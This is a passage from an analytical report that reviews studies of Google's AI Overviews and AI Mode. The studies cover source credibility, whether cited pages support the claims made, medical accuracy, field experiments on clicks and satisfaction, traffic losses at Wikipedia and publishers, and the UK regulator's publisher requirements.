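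Grossman and colleagues found much less overlap, because they compared individual pages rather than whole websites. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages in the two lists combined. Overviews and ordinary results averaged 0.18, which means they typically shared about three of the roughly nine pages in each list. The similarity between Overviews and Gemini was only 0.11, even though Google makes both.

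Low overlap doesn't mean either list is bad. By a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results differed even more from Bing's than from the sources of Google's own overviews.

The first result in an ordinary search came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites 53% of the time, compared with 40% for the first source in an overview. Overviews were also less likely to cite government and educational institutions, and more likely to cite Google's own sites, including YouTube.

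### Are the cited sources more or less credible?

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about the credibility of the sources that AI Overviews cite. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Sinan Aral and colleagues found that these sources are less credible on average than those returned by traditional search. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news websites. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, and those on the first page of results averaged 0.611.

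The result depends on which search results go into the comparison:

| Search results included | Average for search results | Average for overview sources |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First 3 links | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First 5 links | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First 10 links | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The averages for overviews change slightly because not every query has a scored site in each comparison. The table mainly shows the effect of the lower part of the page. The first pages in this study had about 32 links each, far more than the traditional ten, and half of those links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with only 14% of the overviews' sources. Since people mostly look at the top of the list, the first few rows are a better guide to what an overview replaces, and ordinary search has a small lead in those rows.

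Xu and colleagues also point to differences in method. Aral and colleagues used broad credibility classes from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and these classes hide differences between the sites within them. They also used a fixed set of queries in 243 countries and collected their data before overviews reached their present scale.

However, differences in the queries, the dates and the set of search results are more likely causes of the disagreement than the choice of ratings. When Xu and colleagues repeated their whole-page comparison with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, overviews still scored higher. A third measure, based on links between news sites, showed no clear difference.

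The other two audits support the idea that the set of results matters. Agnoli and colleagues compared each overview's sources with the top five ordinary results on six criteria, such as whether they named an expert author and disclosed funding. Ordinary results did better on four criteria and about the same on the other two. Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and less on academic and government health services.

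For the queries about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the overviews' sources were rated as having questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% of the top ordinary search results and 15.0% of Gemini's sources. All the differences between overviews and ordinary results are small. About half the sources in the politician test had no rating, and a website's rating doesn't show whether a particular page is reliable.

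### Does the same question get the same answer?

Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and kind of device. The average Jaccard similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for overviews, and 0.46 for Gemini.

They then edited 200 queries in ways that shouldn't affect the meaning, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. They compared the results using the measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, on which 1 means identical. Ordinary results scored 0.86 when the query was repeated and 0.74 when it was edited, while the sources in overviews scored 0.69 and 0.49. When the sources changed more, so did the text of the overview, so two people who word the same question slightly differently can read different answers.

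This matters most for contested subjects. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether robots should be part of the military. An affirmative or negative answer opened 33.4% of the overviews, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses. Some may have presented both sides further down, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have seen only one.

### Do the cited pages support what the overview claims?

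Xu and colleagues also checked the overviews against their sources. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited, except social media and video sites. This produced 98,020 verdicts on 7,491 overviews.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
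| Supported in looser terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., judging by earlier years |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page has 2023) |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it without entering orbit) |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

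Overall, 4.1% of claims conflicted with at least one cited page, and 7.0% did not appear in any. Because these errors were spread widely and overviews averaged about 13 claims each, only 42% of overviews had support for every claim, although fewer than 3% had support for less than half.

Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, with the same number from each category, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had judged the claims too generously.

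A claim can be true even if the cited pages don't support it. For example, AXS may well have sold Coachella tickets, though none of the cited pages mentioned it. Weather forecasts are a clearer example. The support rate for climate queries was only 48%, mainly because Google took temperatures and rainfall from a live feed, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers' program read them.

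The researchers also couldn't check social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%, so the true share is probably between the two.

A claim can also be false even when a cited source supports it. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues saw an overview that named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account had reported a win. A check against that post would have found the claim supported.

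Better sources wouldn't necessarily fix these problems, because a model can misreport a reliable source too. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an overview's sources had little to do with whether those sources supported its claims. A field experiment that hid overviews from some users found that overviews reduce clicks on ordinary links, so few readers are likely to notice such errors.

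### How did overviews do on medical questions?

Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI developed for medical chatbots. For each question, physicians had written a list of things a good response should or shouldn't include, each worth up to 10 points, positive or negative. A response might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for telling someone to take a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. An overview that gained 12 points and lost 4, out of a possible 20, would score 40%.

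The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to apply these criteria to 3,474 overviews. In an earlier set of 3,000 judgements by physicians, the model had agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with each other.

Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring 54.2% on accuracy criteria and 21.6% on completeness criteria. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of their content was wrong. Of the 861 overviews checked for factual errors in general, 93.4% passed. In emergencies, 94.9% told people to seek care with appropriate urgency.

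The overviews did worse where physicians had anticipated a particular mistake. For 2,065 questions, the criteria named an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions made at least one such claim. One recommended checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The general check missed many of these cases.

The scores partly depend on how the test was designed. Physicians wrote its criteria for chatbot responses, which were somewhat longer than overviews, and short answers lose points for what they omit. The questions were also unusually long, averaging 44 words. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis with shorter questions that didn't involve a conversation, and their main conclusions held. But even the shorter questions resemble requests to a chatbot more than a typical search such as "flu symptoms".

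### Why do the support rates differ so much?

Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews, and found far weaker support. A classifier named HallOumi labeled 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by a page cited for them. HallOumi was stricter than people, so the team corrected for its errors and estimated the share at 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all the statements.

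Xu and colleagues had found support for 89% of claims overall and 95% of health claims. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their own questions were harder and that the two teams used different models as judges.

The first explanation can explain only part of the gap. In the medical audit, support fell from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex, and even 52% is far below 95%. The choice of judge also affects the result. In a sample of 100 statements, people marked 67% as supported, while HallOumi marked 54%.

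Two other differences in method probably matter. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it up, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to that statement. A correct sentence with the wrong link would therefore count as supported only under the first method. Xu and colleagues also split sentences into single facts. If a page supports three of the four facts in a sentence, their method records 75% support, but a judge assessing the whole sentence may record none.

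The higher of the two figures is therefore closer to the share of an overview that comes from its sources, and the lower one to how often the page linked beside a statement contains it. The same classifier gave a figure between the two, 67%, when its developer, Oumi, tested overviews for the *New York Times*.

### How does Google describe its accuracy?

In May 2024, after overviews had given some widely mocked answers, including advice to put glue on pizza, Google (2024) defended the feature in a blog post. Google said that in its own tests overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but it didn't give a rate for either. It also said that overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other language models do, because they draw on web results. It attributed most errors to misreading the query or a nuance of language, or to a lack of good information on the subject.

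The audits partly support this. Most claims in overviews do appear in the cited pages, at least for trending topics, and the boxing answer presented a joke as news, which is the kind of error Google described. But some overviews contradict their own sources, so retrieval doesn't reliably stop the model from getting a fact wrong. Matching the accuracy of featured snippets is also a weak assurance for medical questions. The audits didn't measure the accuracy of snippets, so they can't test that comparison, and Google's tests are now more than two years old.

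The medical audit raises a more basic doubt about Google's explanation that overviews are accurate because they rely on retrieved pages. If that is right, overviews with better support from their sources should score higher on the physicians' criteria. Agnoli and colleagues found no such relationship in the full sample, and only a very weak one for the shorter questions. About 9% of overviews cited no sources, and they scored as well on accuracy and completeness as the rest (40.4% compared with 39.2%).

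Gemini may answer many medical questions from what it learned in training and add links afterwards. Alternatively, the retrieved pages may lack the details physicians look for, so sticking to them brings no benefit. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to give the same model the same questions with retrieval switched off.

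## Do people find what they need more easily?

"Better search" can mean at least four things. Trained raters may find the results more relevant, or users may finish sooner, be happier with the experience, or make better decisions. One can improve without the others, since a quick wrong answer saves time and may still please the user.

The evidence that learned ranking improved search is mainly about relevance, because Google tests new models with paid raters and academic benchmarks use graded pages. Outside researchers have run experiments on time, satisfaction and decisions, but these mostly compare an answer written by a language model with a list of links. Learned ranking usually produces that list too, so the experiments are much better evidence about the effect of written answers than about the effect of learned ranking.

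### What happens when AI Overviews disappear?

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested AI Overviews on people's everyday searches. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks and could change Google's results page before they saw it. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers excluded 19 people for working as search raters for Google.

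The extension randomly put each person in one of three groups for two weeks in early 2026. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. The extension removed every AI Overview for another 374 people and moved the rest of the page up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their behaviour to suit the researchers.

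Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. The April draft gives these results for the control group and the group without overviews:

| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| With an overview | Share with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| With an overview at the top of the page | Organic clicks per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
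| With an overview lower down | Organic clicks per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| With no overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When Google showed an overview, people made 38% fewer organic clicks than they would have without it. The June revision used slightly fewer searches and gave similar figures. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a 39.8% loss of organic clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. Across all searches, including those without an overview, the April figures are 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, a loss of about a fifth.

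The last row of the table is a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The difference between the groups there is small enough to be due to chance. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. However, Google chose where to put them, so the queries with lower overviews may have differed in other ways.

Hiding an overview added more clicks per search for people older than 37 (0.32) than for younger people (0.18). It also added more for people who were comfortable with AI tools (0.28) than for the rest (0.15).

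For the person searching, a lost click could be good or bad. If the overview answered the question, it saved them a visit to another site. Google has argued that the remaining clicks are higher quality, which would make sense if overviews mostly prevent pointless visits. Agarwal and Sen checked how often people pressed the back button, how often they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference between the groups on any measure. The visits that overviews prevented therefore seem to have been about as engaging as the others, although the researchers couldn't see whether a visit led to a purchase.

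### Did people miss the overviews?

At the end of the study, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, on a scale from 1 to 5. People with and without overviews gave average ratings of about 4 on all three. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert visits from other websites without a measurable gain for users.

This conflicts with Google's account. Reid (2025), writing as head of Google Search in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, said the company's data show that people are happier with AI in search and are searching more than ever. She gave no satisfaction figures that outsiders could check. But the experiment is weak evidence on the number of searches. People in the control group made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, and those without overviews made 5 fewer, with a margin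 of error of about 17 either way, so overviews could have increased searching by more than a quarter or reduced it by a tenth.

The survey may also miss small benefits. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert, Agarwal said that people might enjoy a small convenience at the time but not remember it two weeks later. If each overview saved 20 seconds, about 41 overviews per person would save 14 minutes in total, or a minute a day, which is a real saving but easy to forget. The survey did detect a large change in the AI Mode group, where ratings fell sharply.

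A direct measure of time would help answer this question. Agarwal and Sen's plan for the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), listed time spent on the search page as a main outcome and the satisfaction survey as a secondary one. The April draft reports the survey but not the time. Time on the search page would still be an incomplete measure, since someone who leaves quickly may then spend ten minutes on the wrong website.

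The participants were also unusual in that they were paid, agreed to let researchers track their browsing, and used desktop computers. On a phone, an overview takes up more of the screen and opening several pages is more of a nuisance, so people might miss overviews more if they were removed, or find them more annoying. Nobody checked what the participants learned, so a high rating doesn't mean that someone found the right answer.

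The effect on clicks seems to last beyond the first two weeks. After those two weeks, the researchers swapped the two groups, and about 60% of participants still had the extension installed. Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent, and that participants clicked on more organic results whenever overviews were hidden.

### AI Mode was less popular

People sent to AI Mode made 0.36 organic clicks per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Compared with the control group, they rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower, the quality of information 1.15 points lower and ease of finding it 0.87 points lower.

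Many people in this group dropped out. Some removed the extension, and others installed another one that forced Google to show a plain list of links. The survey covered only people who stayed for the full two weeks. They probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the true fall in satisfaction was probably larger. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

The low ratings are limited evidence against AI Mode, though, because the extension used it for every search, including ones where someone only wanted to reach their bank's website. Normally people choose AI Mode when they think it will help. The experiment shows that people dislike it as a complete replacement for ordinary search, but doesn't show how well it works for the questions they would choose to ask it.

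A second field experiment, with 1,100 people, reached similar conclusions. *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (Wang, Gleason and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Google with a version without AI features and a version with only AI Mode. Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click by 8.8 percentage points, while AI Mode alone lowered it by 18.8 points (summarised in Lazuk, *Examining New Research*, 2026).

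AI Mode also lowered people's ratings of trust, satisfaction, usefulness and control. They complained that it showed fewer sources and made particular websites hard to reach. The share who used a rival search engine rose by 11.2 percentage points. People spent longer on each search session but had fewer sessions, so it isn't clear whether AI Mode saved them time.

### Faster answers, but not always better decisions

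To measure time and accuracy, researchers need to give people tasks with known answers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Half the task was finding four measurements and half was arithmetic. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a conventional search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now long out of date.

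Each person made five choices. The first four involved popular cars that the model usually got right. The researchers picked the fifth because the model tended to wrongly give the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the back seats up instead of folded down.

| Measure | Conventional search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
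| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The language model halved the time people took and did not measurably reduce their accuracy on the routine choices, where the difference between 92% and 95% could easily be chance. On the fifth choice, people mostly accepted whatever answer the model gave. Of the 51 people using the model, 30 asked only one question. Of those 30, the 23 who got a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the 7 who got a right answer all chose the right one. The 11 people who asked at least four questions all chose correctly, because all the answers they got were correct.

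People rated the two tools as equally reliable, although many of those using the model had just received a wrong answer. Because people can be satisfied with wrong answers, the satisfaction scores in the Google experiments can't show whether overviews help people make good decisions.

The researchers chose the question to fool the model, so the 47% is not an estimate of how often people go wrong in real life. The harm from such errors depends on how common they are. If one question in twenty were like the fifth choice, overall accuracy would fall by about two percentage points. Many people might accept that in return for halving their search time when buying a car, but perhaps not when checking a drug dose.

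In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make people more careful. They gave 120 people a tool based on GPT-3, an older model that gives a probability for each token it writes. For some people, the tool highlighted a number in red if its probability was 50% or less. On a question that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the other numbers were also highlighted in green. Most of the improvement came from people asking again when they saw red.

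Highlighting works only if the model's errors come with low confidence. The researchers arranged this in the test by supplying the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard question. A false number given with high confidence would get no red mark, and might even get a green one.

### Do the results apply to current search tools?

Today's tools make fewer mistakes of this kind, and they show sources. But Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews, so checking them is still useful. An unsupported claim can still be true, so this figure is not an error rate that can be used in the calculation above.

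In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population, participants said they trusted generated search less than traditional search on average. However, Aral, Li and Zuo report in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) that links to references raise trust in generated answers. That helps people if the links support the answer, but Spatharioti's participants rarely checked a suspicious number, and clicks on the sources in overviews made up only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data.

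Most comparisons make it hard to tell what causes the difference between two tools, because the tools find their information in different ways. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) avoids this problem by analysing an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post* website in late 2024. Some saw ordinary results, and others saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same articles with the same retrieval system, so the AI answer was the main difference between what they saw.

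The paper reports that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse and also increased the information they had in common. These findings concern what people read, and don't show whether someone looking for a fact found it sooner or found the right one.

The evidence on speed is good for tasks that require combining several facts, but people's accuracy depends heavily on whether the model is right. None of these experiments measured the outcomes of decisions people make using the overviews Google shows now.

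### How much is search worth to people?

To estimate how much people value search engines and other online services, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, asked large numbers of Americans whether they would give up a type of service for a year in exchange for money. By varying the offer, they estimated the amount at which half of people would accept. In 2017, this was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps.

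These choices were hypothetical, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept in practice. The size of the estimate still suggests that many people would find it very difficult to go a year without any search engine.

The $17,530 estimate is almost no help in valuing learned ranking, though, because people were asked about losing all search engines, including simple ones. A person who wants that much to give up search entirely might want $20 or $2,000 to go back to the Google of 2014. The estimate was lower in 2016, at $14,760, but the uncertainty ranges for the two years overlap, and many things besides ranking could have made search more valuable.

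Measurements of time saved also don't isolate the effect of ranking. In *A Day without a Search Engine* (2014), Chen, Jeon and Kim had people answer questions either on the web or in a university library without web access. The web searches took about 7 minutes on average and the library searches about 22. This large saving comes from having an index of the web as well as from ranking it well.

To measure how much people value learned ranking, researchers would have to offer them a choice between two working search engines, one with learned ranking and one without. People would also need to use both for a while, since they can't easily judge from a description how often a worse ranking would leave them without the results they need.

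### Has search got worse?

Many people complain that Google's results have filled up with advertising and pages written to rank well. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Is Google Getting Worse?*. For about a year from October 2022, they repeatedly collected the top results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 product-review queries, such as "best headphones". They got Google's results through Startpage, a search site that passes queries on to Google.

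For each page, the researchers measured signs of search engine optimisation, features of the text such as how repetitive it was, and affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader buys something. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the search results did. Pages that ranked higher were, on average, more optimised, had more affiliate links and showed more signs of low-quality text.

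The change over the year was less clear than the paper's title suggests. Google's results improved somewhat on affiliate spam, and its anti-spam updates visibly helped, but the effects mostly faded. Text quality tended to decline on all three search engines. The researchers describe a continuing contest in which spammers adapt to each update.

Google replied that the study looked only at product reviews and didn't reflect the overall quality of search. It also pointed out that the study found Google had improved and performed better than its competitors. Both points are fair. Product reviews are a good place to look for spam because it is most profitable there, but they reveal little about how well search handles queries such as "when does the post office close".

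The study has other limitations. An affiliate link doesn't make a review bad, since honest reviewers need an income too. The text measures are only rough substitutes for asking readers whether a page helped. DuckDuckGo takes many of its results from Bing, so the study covers fewer than three independent engines. One year of data also can't show whether Google is worse than it was in 2010, which is what most complaints are about.

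The study also can't show whether learned ranking caused the problem. RankBrain and DeepRank were already in use when data collection began, so there is no earlier period to compare. Repeating keywords might be less effective with learned models, but these models might also rank pages higher for imitating the style of a good review. Spam would have increased in any case as it became cheaper to write.

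Google announced changes to its ranking and spam rules in March 2024 and later said they had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. This is Google's own measurement, and the company didn't publish the data behind it. An independent test would require rerunning the same queries and having people judge the pages, preferably without knowing which year they came from.

### What has nobody tested?

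No public experiment seems to have switched off learned ranking for ordinary users. The two experiments with browser extensions removed AI-written answers but left the ranking unchanged. The *Washington Post* experiment also kept retrieval the same for everyone. A separate field experiment paid people to use Bing, which changed the index, layout and brand as well as the ranking.

Google came closer to measuring whether people find what they need more easily when it privately and deliberately made some users' search results worse, but the published account leaves out how much of the change came from machine-learned signals.

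Outsiders could run a limited version of this test with the kind of extension that Agarwal and Sen built. It could re-sort the links on Google's page using BM25 and PageRank, then measure how long people take to finish set tasks and how often they get them right. But Google's learned models would still have helped choose which links were on the page. A full test would also need the links those models rejected, which only Google has.

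## What happens to the websites that supply the information?

AI Overviews depend on people continuing to publish pages that Google can retrieve. Visits bring in the money for many of those pages, because visitors see advertisements and may later subscribe or buy something. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it finds new volunteers and donors among its readers. Someone who reads an overview and clicks nothing may lose nothing that day. But if a search engine answers from such pages without sending people to them, there may eventually be less for anyone to find, including people who never read the overviews.

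Being summarised doesn't have to hurt a site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, review earlier studies of Google News, which lists articles from many publishers. Traffic to other publishers fell when Google News dropped Associated Press articles, and traffic to Spanish publishers fell when the service became unavailable in Spain in 2014, apparently because the listings had been sending them readers. An overview could also send readers to sites through its links, but it can answer the reader's question itself, which a headline usually doesn't.

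### What did people's browsing records show?

The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and published its first results that July. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed the same records with a statistical model in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

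The panel visited Google results pages 91,121 times. On 10 and 11 April, the researchers collected the results page for each search and found an overview on about 18% of them. They then looked at what people had done after each search.

| What the person did next | Pages with an overview | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
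| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't measure the effect of overviews, because Google chooses which searches get one. It tends to choose questions with short answers, and people might not have clicked much after those even without an overview. The researchers also collected the pages after the browsing month, so they will have misclassified whether some searches had an overview, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it was.

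Chapekis and colleagues tried to compare similar searches by using a model that accounted for a query's length, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person clicked in general. For a short keyword query, the odds of a click were still about half as high when there was an overview. The gap narrowed for longer queries. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the model's coefficients imply odds only about a fifth lower, though some of those coefficients are statistically uncertain.

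These controls describe the wording of a query but not what the person wanted. The model barely distinguishes "Who directed the film Sinners" from "who offers the best home insurance", but the first needs only a name. Chapekis and colleagues say that their data can't support a causal claim. Still, the raw gap turned out to be a fair guide. Agarwal and Sen hid overviews at random in an experiment and found that the overviews cut organic clicks by nearly 40%.

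### How much did Wikipedia lose?

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Wikipedia's detailed public traffic figures to compare English articles with the same articles in other languages. Google launched overviews for all US users in May 2024 but didn't bring them to Germany or France that year. A worldwide change in interest in volcanoes should affect traffic to both the English and the German article on volcanoes, so the researchers treat any extra fall in traffic to the English articles as the effect of overviews. This method is called difference-in-differences.

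The October 2026 version of their paper compares visits from search engines to about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and about 530,000 that exist in both English and French. After the launch, the English articles lost about 5.5% of their search visits relative to the German ones and 4.8% relative to the French ones.

The loss of about 15% cited in earlier accounts comes from the February 2026 version, which compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. That version counted all page views, not just visits from search, and used March 2024, when Google began testing overviews, as its starting point. But its figure seems to be higher mainly because it compared numbers of views instead of percentages. The averages below come from that version's data, with the four other languages pooled.

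| Daily views per article | Before | After | Change in views | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −17% |
| The other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −14% |

Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221 views, which is 15% of the English average. This assumes that without overviews, an article with 1,458 views would have lost the same 21 views as an article with 153. More plausibly, it would have lost the same percentage, or about 197 views, and overviews would explain only the remaining 45 or so. The February version also compared percentages as a check and found a loss of 3.5%. The later version uses percentages for its main result.

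The smaller estimate is therefore the better one, but it isn't very precise. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan pretended that overviews had arrived two months early, they correctly found no fall, but the languages hadn't moved exactly in step before the launch. The data rule out zero effect only if the monthly drift between English and German after the launch was at most 40% as large as the biggest shift before it (35% for French). Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider this robust because it allows for drift in each of eight months, but a single repeat of the biggest earlier shift would exceed the limit.

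The method would also count anything else that reduced English searches from May 2024, such as people switching to chatbots. But many readers of English Wikipedia live in countries that didn't have overviews yet, which lowers the estimate. That is one reason 5% and 40% can both be right. Another is that the 40% applies only to searches that showed an overview in early 2026, while the 5% covers all visits from search in 2024, most of which probably involved no overview.

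### Does Google send websites fewer clicks in total?

Google disputes that its AI search features have sharply reduced traffic to websites. In an August 2025 blog post, Reid wrote that total organic clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the person doesn't quickly return to the results. She attributed reports of dramatic declines to flawed methods, isolated examples and losses that began before the AI features. The post gives no figures that outsiders could check.

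Total clicks to websites can stay stable even if overviews reduce clicks per search. In Agarwal and Sen's data, overviews cut clicks per search by about a fifth overall, so people would have to search nearly a quarter more to make up for it. Google says that people are searching more. But clicks might have grown without overviews, so a stable total doesn't show that websites lost no clicks to them. The total also doesn't show shifts between sites. Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others, especially those with forums, videos and podcasts, were gaining it.

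The claim about quality has less support, because Agarwal and Sen found no sign that the remaining visits were more engaged.

More recently, Reid has argued that the pages people skip are easy to replace. In an interview quoted in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026), she said that a page built only to give Japan's time zone isn't very useful, but that people still want in-depth research and personal expertise. She may be right about what readers want, but a site's simple pages may help pay for its deeper ones, and the visits Wikipedia lost weren't to shallow pages.

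### Are sites losing money, and are they publishing less?

Together, a randomised experiment and a comparison across languages provide good evidence that overviews reduce visits. It is harder to tell how much a particular publisher has lost. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89%, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That was the largest fall it reported, and it was seeking the regulator's help. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that the US publisher People Inc. lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026. Neither figure separates the effect of overviews from the effects of ranking changes or readers' move to other apps.

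None of the studies above measured a publisher's income, so the evidence on revenue is mostly calculated from assumptions. In February, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assumed that a typical page shows 3.7 advertisements that people see, that advertisers pay $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand showings, and that the publisher keeps 70%. On those assumptions, a publisher would lose about $8,500 to $24,300 for every million page views it lost. The actual loss could be higher if some of those readers would have subscribed, or lower if many of them block advertisements.

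There is almost no direct evidence on whether people are producing less information, which is the most important question for ordinary users. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan don't estimate how many articles people wrote or edited. They cite a natural experiment on Chinese Wikipedia as evidence that changes in the size of the community can affect how much people contribute, but it doesn't show what a 5% loss of search visits would do. A commercial site with less income might publish less or start charging readers, in which case the information would still exist but fewer people could see it.

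Researchers could test this by comparing the numbers of new articles, edits and reporters' jobs at sites more and less exposed to overviews. Users are unlikely to notice a decline, because they can't see which pages would otherwise have been written.

### What does the UK require of Google?

In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in search. This means that Google has substantial and entrenched market power, and it lets the CMA set rules for the company without finding that it broke the law. The first was the publisher conduct requirement of 3 June 2026. (A separate CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) covers the order of results.) Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1)*, which applies to what Google shows people in the UK, the company must:

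- let any website withhold its content from Google's AI, both as training data and as material for answers
- not rank a site lower in ordinary results for doing so
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them
- give publishers detailed data on how people engage with their content in AI features.

The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a one-page summary, specifies that the data must include clicks and click-through rates, combined across AI features. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let sites withhold individual pages.

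Google objected that controls for single pages would force it to crawl the web constantly and give users a fragmented experience. In its reasons for the decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA replied that it had seen no evidence of extra crawling. It agreed with Google in refusing publishers' requests for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly because too many options could confuse publishers. A publisher that feels it must appear in AI Overviews therefore has to accept AI Mode as well.

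In September 2025, the judge in the US antitrust case declined to give publishers a similar right. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) quotes his explanation that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". She argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied the missing evidence, too late for that case but in time for regulators in the European Union, Brazil and India. American publishers can opt out anyway, because Google made its new control available worldwide on 31 August 2026.

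### What happened when sites could opt out?

Few large publishers seem to have tried Google's AI opt-out. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews, as saying "Everyone is holding off." *The Economist*'s publisher hadn't tested the control either. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that some publishers can't use it because their new deals with Google rule it out.

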